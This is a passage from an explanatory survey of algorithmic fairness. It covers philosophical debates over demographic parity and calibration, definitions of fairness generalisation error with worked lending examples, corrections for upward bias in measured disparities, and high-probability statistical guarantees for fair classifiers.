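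If past injustice has caused a difference in ability between men and women, whether parity is the right criterion depends on what the company cares about. If it cares about ability on the day of the test, the difference is real and parity is the wrong criterion. If it cares about the potential people were born with, it may assume that the groups are equal and enforce parity. Friedler and colleagues leave this choice to the decision-maker. They mention the economist John Roemer's view that people disagree about when in life society should stop levelling the playing field and hold individuals responsible for their own choices.

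### Equal potential and unjust disadvantage

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that Friedler's framework uses moral words for mathematical properties. In this framework, "fairness" means that people who are close in ability receive similar decisions. If an injustice has shaped people's abilities, such decisions may not be fair in the ordinary sense.

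They therefore separate innate potential from realised ability, and use "life's bias" for whatever makes groups with the same potential end up with different abilities. In their lending example, which comes from the researcher Reuben Binns, women have repaid fewer loans than men. The records may misrepresent how reliable women are because lenders were more lenient with men who paid late. Or women may really find it harder to repay because they are more often single parents.

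In both situations, a woman who is refused a loan is disadvantaged by something outside her control. She is not responsible for the lenders' leniency towards men or for social arrangements that leave single parents short of money. Hertweck and colleagues argue that if the leniency is a reason to correct the decision, then so are the social arrangements. This is the strongest general argument for parity in the literature, because it applies even when every measurement is accurate.

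Some differences in ability also come from choices, for which people may be responsible. The argument therefore implies that a decision-maker should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and the difference between them comes from biased measurement or unjust disadvantage.

Applying the rule requires a theory of which disadvantages are unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that all inequalities for which people are not responsible are unjust, at least where institutions could prevent or correct them. The philosopher John Rawls accepts inequalities that reflect native talent and motivation, provided that the class people are born into does not influence them and the system does as much as possible for the least advantaged. Others think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this is more common in some cultures and raises test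 scores there.

This matters for the version of the hiring case in which more men chose the sales course. Individuals can choose differently, but two large groups with equal potential seem unlikely to choose differently on average unless something outside their control influenced them, such as teachers encouraging the boys more. A strict luck egalitarian could therefore deny that the innocent explanation is ever true of men and women as groups. Hertweck and colleagues raise this difficulty but only partly answer it. One of their replies requires rejecting luck egalitarianism, and the other relies on groups that did not start out equal.

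### Two cases against the rule

Having built this rule, Hertweck and colleagues reject it as a general principle, using one counterexample for each direction of "if and only if".

In the first case, a severe disorder affects some unborn children. The natural risk is the same in every group, but discrimination has left one group poor and living near chemical factories, whose pollution raises the risk. A treatment during pregnancy cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. Suppose a perfectly accurate test finds the disorder in 10 of every 1,000 pregnancies in the poor group and 5 of every 1,000 in the other. The groups have equal potential and the difference is unjust, so the rule requires equal treatment rates. Doctors would then have to leave sick children in the poor group untreated, or give healthy children in the other group a treatment that harms them.

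The objection to parity is that any departure from the accurate test harms someone without helping anyone, in addition to lowering the total benefit. The test already gives each person the decision that is best for them, so nobody has a complaint against it.

This refutes the rule as a universal claim, but it is a weak objection in the case of hiring. A healthy patient doesn't want the treatment, whereas most rejected applicants do want the job, including many who would do it badly. Hertweck and colleagues respond that many favourable decisions can harm the people who receive them, such as a place at a university that is too demanding. Some applicants would be harmed in this way, but unless all of them would be, someone still has a complaint.

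In the second case, drones rescue people from a flood. They save more lives per flight in the crowded city, where most of one group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the other group lives. A system that maximises the number of rescues might give the city group ten times the chance of being saved. The groups live apart because of a mild and innocent preference for neighbours from their own group, so there is no injustice and no biased measurement. Hertweck and colleagues still think that parity matters here, because everyone equally deserves rescue. They would balance it against the number of lives saved, and they admit that the example is less robust than the first.

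One can accept this judgement about the flood without thinking that groups matter in themselves. If each person has an equal claim to rescue, each should have the same chance, and equal rates between groups follow. Under a principle from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, whatever their group. Living in a suburb does not justify a lower chance of rescue, so the principle also leads to parity in the flood. But if sales ability justifies unequal chances of a sales job, the principle requires only that equally able men and women have equal chances.

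### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues against parity with an example that involves no injustice. Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is weighted and labelled with its true probability of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

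Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins are expected to land heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm predicts heads for 60% of the people in room A and 50% of those in room B, which violates demographic parity. It also violates equalized odds, because the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B.

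Hedden concludes that neither criterion is necessary for fairness, since this algorithm is perfectly fair and no other could predict better. Hedden examines 11 statistical criteria and rules out all but calibration as necessary for fairness. Calibration is stricter than sufficiency because it also requires the share of people with a given score who turn out positive to equal that score. Violating any of the other ten criteria may still be evidence that something is wrong.

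Hedden judges predictions, not the decisions people base on them. If accurate predictions lead to unjust results, the injustice may lie in society or in how an institution uses the predictions. The remedy could then be reparations, tax changes, or different cut-offs for different groups.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the coin example differs from most real predictions. A statistician can learn a coin's probability by tossing it many times, but a person lives each decade only once. To estimate a 50-year-old's risk of dying from cancer within ten years, the statistician observes, say, 1,000 people of that age and assigns the share who died to each new person. Viganò and colleagues think this is morally different because it may conflict with a person's right to be treated as an individual. Such predictions may therefore have to meet further conditions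 to be fair, such as equalized odds.

The reply shows that Hedden's first example leaves a gap, but not that parity fills it. Hedden's second example assigns people at random to rooms and uses any well-calibrated algorithm that predicts something like loan default. Such an algorithm would normally have learned from other borrowers, so the difference between coins and people is a weaker objection to this example.

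A defender of parity could reply more simply that rooms are not like sexes or races. Hedden admits that nobody has oppressed people for being in room A, and that the room has no effect on the coin. The example refutes the claim that parity must hold between any two groups, but not the narrower claim that it must hold between groups with a history of unjust treatment. A defender of the narrower claim would have to answer the case of the polluted neighbourhood instead.

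Calibration has critics as well. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that violating it is unfair in some contexts and not in others, so a judgement about one example does not generalise to others. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the popular idea that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" in every group, and denies that calibration has a special moral advantage over other group criteria.

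### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies these positions to the 80 sales jobs. Each pair shows how many men and how many women the company should hire, assuming that men and women have equal innate potential.

| Position | Past injustice | Biased measurement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity in every case | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 |
| Hardt and colleagues, with the test result as the label | 50 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 50 / 30 |
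| Friedler and colleagues, if present ability matters | 50 / 30 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 30 |
| Friedler and colleagues, if potential at birth matters | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 |
| The rule that Hertweck and colleagues construct and then reject as universal | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 30 |
| Hedden (on the prediction only) | Fair | Unfair if calibration is necessary | Fair |

There is little real disagreement about biased measurement. Equalized odds leads to selecting 50 men and 30 women only because the label is wrong, and would lead to selecting 40 of each if the label were true ability. Calibration also fails, because a woman with a given score is more likely to be capable than a man with the same score.

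The positions differ most over past injustice. Everyone can agree that employers wronged the women by refusing to train them, but the dispute is over whether this company, which may have had no part in that, should make up for it by turning away 10 men who can do the job. Under Hertweck's responsibility argument, the women should not be disadvantaged by an exclusion they are not responsible for. The 10 men can answer that they are not responsible for it either.

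Some of this dispute is about where the unfairness lies rather than what to do. Hedden would call the test fair but could still support a lower cut-off for women, which would produce 40 hires of each sex. Dwork and colleagues note that one philosophy of affirmative action treats a strong candidate from a disadvantaged group as similar to a strong candidate from the other group, on the grounds that the usual measures miss undeveloped potential. If the company doesn't train the 10 extra women it hires, they may fail in the job, and the result would resemble the self-fulfilling prophecy, though nobody intended it.

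### What lay people consider fair

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) surveyed lay people to find which existing definition of fairness best captures their idea of it. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant compared pairs of models and judged which one discriminated more, and the answers determined which pair came next. To discourage careless answers, they admitted only workers with a 99% approval rate and gave each at most 20 comparisons.

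Many researchers dismiss demographic parity as too crude, but in one study it matched participants' choices better than the other fairness definitions tested, both for predicting criminal risk and for predicting skin cancer. However, the study's researchers assumed that at least one of these definitions represents human judgement well. Their method could find the best match among them even if most people's real view was not included.

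The participants also judged a highly simplified situation. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that many factors beyond true and predicted labels affect people's judgements in real life. One such factor is why the groups differ, which separates most of the philosophical positions. Someone who supports parity as a remedy for past injustice, but not where the differences come from free choices, could not have expressed that view by choosing between two sets of predictions.

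*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticises this study as an example of research that implicitly assumes people judge fairness well enough for their answers to serve as a "ground truth" for testing mathematical definitions. A majority can be wrong about fairness, as majorities often have been about the treatment of minorities, and may overlook what a rule would do to the people it affects. For example, if one group has more skin cancer than another, equal rates of diagnosis mean missed tumours in that group or false alarms in the other, even though equal rates look fair on a screen.

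Survey evidence is more useful for checking the philosophers' premises. Hedden calls the coin algorithm "manifestly fair", and Hertweck and colleagues say the prenatal test should be obviously fair. These are partly predictions about how readers will react, and a survey could test them. Researchers could also describe the 80 sales jobs to three groups of respondents, give each group a different explanation for the test results, and check whether support for hiring 40 men and 40 women differs between the groups. If most people rejected a philosopher's verdict, that would be a reason to re-examine the case, but it wouldn't show which side was mistaken.

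## How the fairness generalisation error is defined

A lender aiming for demographic parity never sees the whole population, so it can measure the parity gap only in a sample, and the first sample it has is usually the one it trained on. Laakom and colleagues define the fairness generalisation error by comparing the gap on the training sample with the average gap the same model would show on fresh samples.

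### The gap on one sample

Suppose a sample S contains n₀ men and n₁ women. The *empirical fairness risk* of a model with parameters w is

Fₛ(w) = | (sum of f(w, x) over the men) / (n₀ + 2) − (sum of f(w, x) over the women) / (n₁ + 2) |

Apart from the 2s, this is the absolute difference between the two groups' mean predictions. If the model outputs only 0 and 1, each sum is the number of people it approves.

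If a lender trains a model on 50 men and 50 women, and the model approves 20 of the men and 22 of the women, the empirical fairness risk is |20/52 − 22/52| = 2/52, or about 0.038. Dividing by the actual group sizes would give rates of 0.40 and 0.44, and a gap of 0.04.

The 2s prevent division by zero when a sample contains nobody from one of the groups. This is rare in a dataset of thousands of people, but if a minority makes up a tenth of the population, 12% of samples of 20 people contain none of its members. Laakom and colleagues also apply the formula in their proofs to subsets of the training sample as small as two people. When the groups are equally common, half of such pairs come from a single group.

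In these cases the number the formula gives is not meaningful. If a sample consists of ten women and the model approves five of them, the risk is 5/12, or 0.42, although there are no men to compare them with. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) instead avoids the problem by stating its result only for samples that contain at least one person from each group. Laakom and colleagues use the plain group sizes in an appendix, where they derive a looser bound with older techniques.

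### Fresh samples of the same size

The *population fairness risk*, F(w), is the average of the empirical fairness risk over all the fresh samples of n people that the lender could draw. It differs from the true parity gap in the population because it takes an absolute value in every sample and then averages, whereas the true gap takes the absolute value once, on the difference between the groups' averages over everybody.

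Suppose the model in the example would approve 40% of all men and 52% of all women, so the true parity gap is 0.12. In fresh samples of 50 men and 50 women, the women's lead varies around 0.12, and in roughly one sample in ten the men are ahead. A sample in which the men lead by 0.04 counts as 0.04, not −0.04, so it doesn't offset the samples in which the women's lead is unusually large. The average gap is therefore about 0.131 when the divisors are the actual group sizes. The 2s added to the divisors multiply every figure by 50/52, which gives a population fairness risk of about 0.126.

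The *fairness generalisation error* is the expected difference between the two risks:

fairness generalisation error = E[F(W) − Fₛ(W)]

The W is capitalised because the trained parameters are random. In the example, the difference is 0.126 − 0.038, or about 0.09. The model looked much fairer on the training data than it will on most samples of new people.

This is the result of one training run. A second lender, with its own 50 men and 50 women, might train a model that has the same true rates but approves 18 of its men and 30 of its women. Its empirical fairness risk is 12/52, or 0.23, and the difference is about −0.10. The fairness generalisation error is the average difference over all the lenders that could have drawn a sample and trained in the same way. It describes a training procedure on a population, and gives little information about the model that one lender trained. A positive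 average is called *fairness overfitting*.

Laakom and colleagues also give a second version of the definition, which uses 2n people arranged in n pairs. A coin toss assigns one person from each pair to the training sample and the other to a test sample. They then subtract the test risk from the training risk, which reverses the sign, so fairness overfitting gives a negative error. The size of the error is the same, because the model was not trained on the n people in the test sample.

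The bounds hold under both sign conventions because the proofs limit the absolute value of the error. With the reversed sign, overfitting makes the error negative, so an upper limit on the signed error alone would not rule out any amount of overfitting.

The paired version also shows why the fresh samples must be the same size as the training sample. Suppose a lender chose a rule before collecting any data, and the rule approves half of all men and half of all women. Its gap averages about 0.08 on samples with 50 people in each group, and about 0.008 on samples with 5,000 in each group. A lender that compared a training sample of 100 people with a test sample of 10,000 would usually find that the rule looks fairer on new people, but only because the larger sample has less noise.

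### Why the risk is not an average over people

The ordinary empirical risk is a sum of separate terms, one per applicant. The empirical fairness risk can't be split this way, for two reasons visible in the formula.

Each person's weight depends on how many people of each group are in the sample, so replacing one person can change the weight of everyone else. In the example, an approved man adds 1/52 to the men's figure. If an approved woman replaces one of the refused men, the sample has 49 men and 51 women. Every approved man then counts for 1/51 and every approved woman for 1/53, and the risk rises from 0.038 to |20/51 − 23/53|, or 0.042. The weights can also be very unequal. In a sample of 10 men and 90 women, an approved man counts for 1/12, nearly eight times as much as an approved woman.

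The other obstacle is the absolute value, which makes whether an approval raises or lowers the risk depend on the decisions about all the other applicants. If the model approves 20 men and 22 women, approving one more man lowers the risk from 2/52 to 1/52, but if it approves 30 men and 22 women, approving one more raises the risk from 8/52 to 9/52.

Applying the formula to each person separately and averaging the results does not measure fairness between the groups. A sample of one man has n₀ = 1 and n₁ = 0, so his risk is a third of his prediction, and the same holds for a woman. In the example, 42 of the 100 people are approved, so the average would be 0.14. It would also be 0.14 if all 42 were men.

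### Measured gaps without unfairness

Because of the absolute value, the measured gap is positive on average even for models that satisfy parity exactly. If the rule that approves half of all men and half of all women is applied to samples of 100 men and 100 women, only about 6% of the samples contain equal numbers of approved men and women. In the rest, one group has more approvals by chance, and these differences don't cancel out in the average because the measured gap can't be negative. The gap averages about 0.056 with the actual group sizes as divisors, and 0.055 with the 2s.

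The average halves each time the groups become four times as large. It is 0.11 with 25 people per group, 0.028 with 400 and still 0.006 with 10,000.

The size of this effect depends on how much the predictions vary within each group. A model that gives every applicant a score of 0.5 has the same mean in both groups in every sample, so its measured gap is always zero when the groups are the same size. If the lender turns those scores into decisions by tossing a coin for each applicant, the average gap on the decisions is 0.056 again. Published gaps for scores are therefore hard to compare with those for decisions, even when the true gap is the same.

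Sampling noise raises the measured risk more for criteria that divide people into smaller groups. For equalized odds, Laakom and colleagues calculate one absolute difference among people with a favourable label and another among those with an unfavourable label, again with 2s in the divisors, and add the two. Suppose half of the 100 men and half of the 100 women would repay. The coin-tossing lender satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its measured risk averages about 0.15 because it is the sum of two differences, each calculated from only 50 people per group.

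The 2s added to the divisors can produce a gap even without noise. A lender that approves everybody satisfies demographic parity in every possible sample, but with 20 men and 80 women its empirical fairness risk is |20/22 − 80/82|, or about 0.067. This is because adding 2 to the divisor lowers the smaller group's mean by 9% and the larger group's by only 2%. The gap is zero when the groups are the same size, and it shrinks as the sample grows, to about 0.007 with 200 men and 800 women.

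A training method that minimised this formula exactly would therefore slightly favour the smaller group. Approving 11 of the 20 men and 41 of the 80 women gives 11/22 and 41/82, both 0.5, so the empirical fairness risk is zero, although the actual approval rates are 55% for men and 51% for women.

Neither effect distorts the fairness generalisation error much, because both occur in the training risk and the population fairness risk and largely cancel in the difference. They do matter to anyone who uses the population fairness risk to estimate the gap in the population, because for small groups it can be well above zero even when the model is perfectly fair.

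### Definitions that use the true parity gap

Other researchers compare the training figure with the true parity gap directly. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, define a "true fairness risk" as the absolute difference between two groups' expected losses. For demographic parity, they choose a loss that ignores the true label and counts everyone who does not receive the favourable prediction. The risk is then the gap between the groups' refusal rates, which equals the gap between their approval rates. Their empirical version divides by the actual group sizes, without the 2s.

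Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, also start from the true parity gap, but they measure the gap on the sample in an unusual way. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of men and women in the population, a sample of n people should contain about n·p₀ men and n·p₁ women. They divide by these expected numbers:

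measured gap = | (men approved) / (n·p₀) − (women approved) / (n·p₁) |

The expression inside the absolute value is an ordinary average over people. An approved man always counts for 1/(n·p₀), regardless of who else is in the sample. This removes the first obstacle to splitting the risk and lets standard tools apply to each group's term.

However, chance variation in the numbers of men and women in the sample looks like a difference in treatment. Suppose men are 20% of the population, a sample of 100 people happens to contain 25 men, and the lender approves everybody. The measured gap is |25/20 − 75/80|, or 0.31. Over all samples of 100 people, it averages about 0.20, although the true gap is zero. A lender would also need to know the population shares, and often does not. Zamani and colleagues use these shares to isolate the effect of learning from the data, and note that dividing by the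 actual numbers of men and women in the sample would add another term to their bound.

A third variant, in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), compares the true gap at the true cut-off with the measured gap at a cut-off estimated from data. The difference therefore includes both any error in placing the cut-off and the noise in counting approvals.

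The definitions differ most clearly for a classifier that the lender fixes before seeing the data. Its training sample is then just another fresh sample, so the error defined by Laakom and colleagues is exactly zero. The true gap minus the average measured gap is zero or negative, at least when approval rates are calculated using the actual group sizes, because noise raises the average measured gap. With 50 people per group, this difference is about −0.011 for a fixed rule that approves 40% of men and 52% of women. With 100 per group, it is about −0.056 for the rule that approves half of each group. Using this difference to measure overfitting would therefore give negative values for rules that learned nothing from the data.

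The two kinds of difference are connected by simple arithmetic:

true gap − training gap = (true gap − population fairness risk) + (population fairness risk − training gap)

In the worked training run, with the 2s included, this is 0.0815 = −0.0058 + 0.0873. The first bracket on the right combines the distortion from taking absolute values in small samples with the effect of the 2s. The second is the run's contribution to the fairness generalisation error. Because the brackets can have opposite signs, a true gap equal to the average training gap does not rule out overfitting.

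The table applies the definitions to four cases. The first three use samples of 200 people from two equally large groups, and the last repeats the run with 50 men and 50 women. The fourth column uses the quantities in Bastian and colleagues, and the fifth gives the average distance between the true and measured gaps, which Zamani and colleagues bound.

| Classifier | True parity gap | Error in Laakom and colleagues | True gap minus average training gap, as in Bastian and colleagues | Average distance, as in Zamani and colleagues |
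|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, approves half of each group | 0 | 0 | −0.056 | 0.080 |
| Fixed in advance, approves all men and no women | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Picked for its zero training gap from many rules that approve half of each group | 0 | 0.055 | 0 | 0 |
| Every training run like the worked example | 0.12 | 0.087 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The second row matters most for reading the research on fairness overfitting. A lender that approves every man and refuses every woman has a fairness generalisation error of zero, because the gap in approval rates is equally large in the training data and in new samples. Laakom and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a model can have a low generalisation error and still be unfair in the population. As with ordinary generalisation error, a small value means only that the training figure is a reliable estimate of the population figure.

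The third row shows the reverse case, which is less often noticed. All the candidate rules are perfectly fair. The lender picks one that happens to approve equal numbers of men and women in its file, and on fresh samples of the same size that rule shows an average gap of 0.055. This counts as fairness overfitting under the 2025 definition, although no group is worse off in the population. The gap is larger than in training only because even a fair rule will usually show some gap on 200 people.

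The best definition depends on what one wants to know. A lender that expects an auditor to test its model on a new sample of similar size needs the fairness generalisation error, which is how much worse the result will be on average than the lender's own training figure. A regulator who cares about the treatment of all future applicants needs a guarantee about the true parity gap, of the kind that Bastian and colleagues prove. The average distance that Zamani and colleagues use suits someone who wants to know how reliable the training figure is in a typical run, because a figure that is too optimistic by 0.10 in one run does not cancel one that is too pessimistic by 0.10 in another.

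Zamani and colleagues also warn against confusing two questions. The first is whether a fairness figure measured on the training data holds for new people, which is what all the definitions above concern. The second is whether a model trained under a fairness constraint stays accurate on new people. Limiting how much the model reveals about the sensitive attributes in its training data does not by itself guarantee either, because the model could reveal nothing about the applicants' sex and still have memorised their other features.

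The order of averaging matters again when the lender's decisions are random. Bastian and colleagues give an example with two classifiers, which in lending could be a rule that approves all men and no women and a rule that does the opposite. Each has a true gap of 1. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to choose the rule, everybody has a 50% chance of approval and the gap of the mixture is zero. If the lender tosses the coin once and applies the chosen rule to everyone, it will refuse either every man or every woman. An average taken before the absolute value is zero for both lenders. Laakom and colleagues take the absolute value for each trained model before averaging, so under their definition an algorithm that produced one of these two rules at random would have an average gap close to 1.

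### Correcting the upward bias

Noise tends to inflate measured gaps, which is a problem for audits as well as for theory. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising how much a model's results differ between groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest group and the average distance from the mean. In simulations where the true differences were known, they divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. All six measures were too high on average, and the excess grew as the groups became smaller.

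Comparisons between attributes can therefore mislead. If an auditor divides users into 15 age groups and 40 language groups, the model will tend to look more unequal by language, even if the true differences are the same size. A company might then retrain the model to fix a disparity that doesn't exist, and make it less accurate for everyone.

The variance between groups is the easiest of these measures to correct, because its bias has an exact formula. The expected measured variance equals the true variance plus the average *sampling variance* of the groups' rates, which is the variation due to chance. For a group of size m with rate r, the sampling variance is r(1 − r)/m. In one of the simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true rate of 0.8. The true variance was zero, but the measured variance should average 0.0032, which corresponds to rates that typically differ from the mean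 by nearly 6 percentage points. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess, a correction that the statistician William Cochran introduced in 1954 for another purpose. They then replace negative results with zero.

With two groups, the correction subtracts both groups' sampling variances from the squared gap. Suppose an auditor takes a fresh sample and finds that the lender approves 20 of 50 men and 26 of 50 women. The squared gap is 0.0144, and the sampling variances add up to about 0.0098. That leaves 0.0046, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.07 instead of 0.12. The corrected squared gap is right on average over many samples, before any negative results are set to zero, but its square root is still biased, so 0.07 is only a rough guide. The correction can also make a particular estimate worse, as it does here, because the sample happened to match the true rates exactly.

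The correction should be used only on fresh data, because it accounts only for noise, which pushes the measured gap up. Choosing a model for its small gap on the training sample also pushes the gap measured on that sample down. In the worked run, the model approved 20 men and 22 women in its training sample, and the corrected gap is zero, but the true gap is 0.12.

Analysts commonly measure the uncertainty of a corrected estimate with the bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculating the estimate each time. Each redraw adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. In 1,000 simulations where all groups had the same true rate, the 95% intervals never contained the true value, whether they used the uncorrected or the corrected variance. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the original correction within each redraw. Their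 "double-corrected" intervals contained the true value in 93.0% to 99.7% of simulations, depending on the scenario.

Lum and colleagues also tried the method on a model for the Adult data that classified 87.3% of the test records correctly. They compared selection rates, false positive rates and true positive rates across five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of race and age. Some of these groups are tiny. The oldest age group makes up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The correction made the most difference for true positive rates. The uncorrected intervals indicated a definite disparity by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. The model may still treat the groups unequally, because the corrected intervals also include values above zero. Lum and colleagues caution that a small measured disparity does not guarantee fairness.

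Another way to avoid the bias is to keep the sign of the difference. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) subtract the selection rate of everyone outside a group from the group's own rate, then test whether the difference could plausibly be due to chance. They object to the usual practice of comparing a gap with a fixed threshold, which treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They also reject an earlier proposal to multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, under which a group that makes up 1% of the population and has a gap of 0.5 would score only 0.005.

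The test uses a normal approximation when there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian estimate, which simulates many sets of true approval rates that fit the data and checks whether zero lies within the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 men and 52 of 100 women. By the normal approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the women's rate minus the men's is −0.02 to 0.26. This includes zero, so the test does not detect a violation. If the lender approves 80 of 200 men and 104 of 200 women, the rates are the same but the interval narrows to 0.02 to 0.22, so the test detects a violation.

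Tests of this kind can detect only extreme discrimination in very small groups. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a lender refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least 9 members of a group of 10 before the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. A lender may pass the test with a smaller group because that group has too few applicants for the test to detect discrimination.

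## Guarantees that hold with high probability

An auditor can use a sample to bound the true parity gap, with some chance that the bound is wrong. The calculation is simplest for a classifier that the lender fixed before anyone looked at the data.

### A classifier fixed in advance

Suppose an auditor records such a classifier's decisions for n₀ men and n₁ women. Each decision about a man is 0 or 1, is independent of the others, and on average equals the true approval rate for men. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m such decisions is likely to stray from the true rate. In the form used by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, it becomes

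P(measured rate is off by α or more) ≤ 2 · exp(−2α²m)

To be 95% sure about both groups, the auditor allows a 2.5% chance of failure in each. Setting the right-hand side to 0.025 and solving for α gives √(ln 80 / 2m), which is 0.047 for 1,000 people. In the worst case the men's rate is too high by this amount and the women's too low, or the reverse, so the errors add up. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ,

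|true gap − measured gap| ≤ √(ln(4/δ) / 2n₀) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2n₁)

With 1,000 people in each group and δ = 0.05, the measured gap is within about 0.094 of the true gap. With 1,000 men and 100 women, the margin is 0.047 + 0.148, or about 0.195, and most of it comes from the smaller group. Adding 9,000 men would lower the margin to 0.163, while adding only 100 women would lower it to 0.152.

The margin is conservative because it has to hold whatever the true approval rates are. If they are 40% and 52%, the normal approximation gives a smaller margin of 0.043 with 1,000 people per group. Part of the gap between the two margins comes from adding the worst-case errors for each group. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once, to the difference in approval rates, gives 0.061. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for small groups and for rates near 0 or 1, where the normal approximation is unreliable.

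Equalized odds needs more data because it divides each group by true label. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) measure the differences between groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate, and flag a classifier if the larger difference exceeds α/2 in the sample. They prove that, with a large enough sample, this test very probably passes a classifier with no true difference and flags one whose true difference is at least α. For 95% certainty and α = 0.1, their formula requires about 207,000 people if the rarest combination of group and label makes up 5% of the population. A classifier whose true difference is between 0 and 0.1 may get either result.

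### A model chosen with the same data

The calculation is invalid when the lender uses the same people to choose the model. Suppose the features reveal each person's sex. The lender stores its 1,000 male and 1,000 female training applicants in a table and approves half of each group. Among all other applicants, it approves every man and refuses every woman. The measured gap on the training data is 0 but the true gap is 1, a difference far larger than the margin of 0.094. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply because the lender chose the decision rule after seeing who was in the sample.

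Choosing among a list of fixed rules causes a milder form of the same problem, because each rule is another chance for a gap to look small by luck.

The remedy is to divide the permitted chance of failure among the candidate rules. With k rules, 4/δ in the formula becomes 4k/δ. For a million rules, the margin is 0.19 with 1,000 people in each group and 0.40 with 1,000 and 100. This is only double the margin for a single rule, because k is inside a logarithm. The limit now holds for all the rules at once, which is called *uniform convergence*, so it holds for whichever rule the lender picks, however it picks it.

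A scoring formula with adjustable weights has infinitely many settings, so a guarantee can't depend on counting them. Theorists instead use the *VC dimension*, the largest number of people for whom the class of models can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For a weighted sum of d features with a cut-off, the VC dimension is d + 1. Kearns and colleagues show that, for a sample of m people, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to √(VC dimension · ln m / m).

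Lookup tables have infinite VC dimension, so the guarantee does not cover them. It also does not cover any other class flexible enough to memorise the sample, even if the training algorithm would never produce the bad models in that class.

### The first theorems for fair training

Woodworth and colleagues applied uniform convergence to equalized odds. In their procedure, the lender splits its data in half. It uses the first half to choose, from a class of rules, the most accurate one whose measured differences in error rates stay below a small tolerance. It uses the second half to correct that rule by choosing four probabilities of approval, one for each combination of the rule's decision and the person's group.

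Before the correction, the guaranteed bound on the true difference gets weaker as the VC dimension grows. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Woodworth and colleagues construct a case in which, with probability at least one half, the uncorrected rule's true difference grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. This difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, while the guaranteed bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bound may still be looser than necessary for large samples.

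Because the correction uses fresh data and sets only four numbers, the sample size needed to keep the true difference below α no longer depends on the VC dimension. It is of the same order as the sample size needed just to detect a difference of α. The accuracy guarantee still depends on the VC dimension.

Training an ordinary classifier and correcting it only afterwards can fail badly. Suppose sex matches the true label for 95% of people and another feature matches it for 90%. The most accurate unconstrained classifier uses sex alone. A correction that sees only this classifier's decisions and each person's sex can satisfy equalized odds only by guessing, so it is wrong half the time. A rule based on the other feature would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong only 10% of the time. But when fairness is built into training, finding the best rule exactly takes far too long for almost any interesting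 class of rules.

Agarwal and colleagues (2018) developed a more practical method, with bounds for both demographic parity and equalized odds. Kearns and colleagues describe the 2017 version as a game in which one player looks for an accurate classifier and the other adjusts the penalties for groups whose rates differ. The result is a random mixture of classifiers. The method relies on a subroutine that finds the best classifier for any given set of penalties. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) uses this method for the training step of Woodworth's procedure. It keeps the procedure's correction step because the trained classifier may still be highly discriminatory if the hypothesis class is complex.

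Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, proved a guarantee for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay. Their theorem covers the most accurate model whose gap in these rates on the training data stays within a tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the gap a lender is aiming for, or sampling noise could exclude the best fair model. Suppose the lender aims for a gap of zero and has a million candidate rules and data on 1,000 people in each group who would repay. Combining the theorem with the union of Hoeffding bounds above gives a tolerance of about 0.20 and guarantees, with 95% probability, that the true gap is at most 0.39.

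Donini and colleagues can't solve this problem efficiently either, so in practice they equalise the groups' average scores among creditworthy people. They show that the gap in decisions exceeds the gap in scores by at most a correction term, which is small if scores and decisions have similar averages within each group. The lender can measure this term on its own data.

Bastian and colleagues also cite Denis and colleagues (2024), who proved a bound for demographic parity in problems with more than two possible predictions. Bastian and colleagues point out that all these bounds apply only to particular algorithms and classifiers.

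### Guarantees for many subgroups

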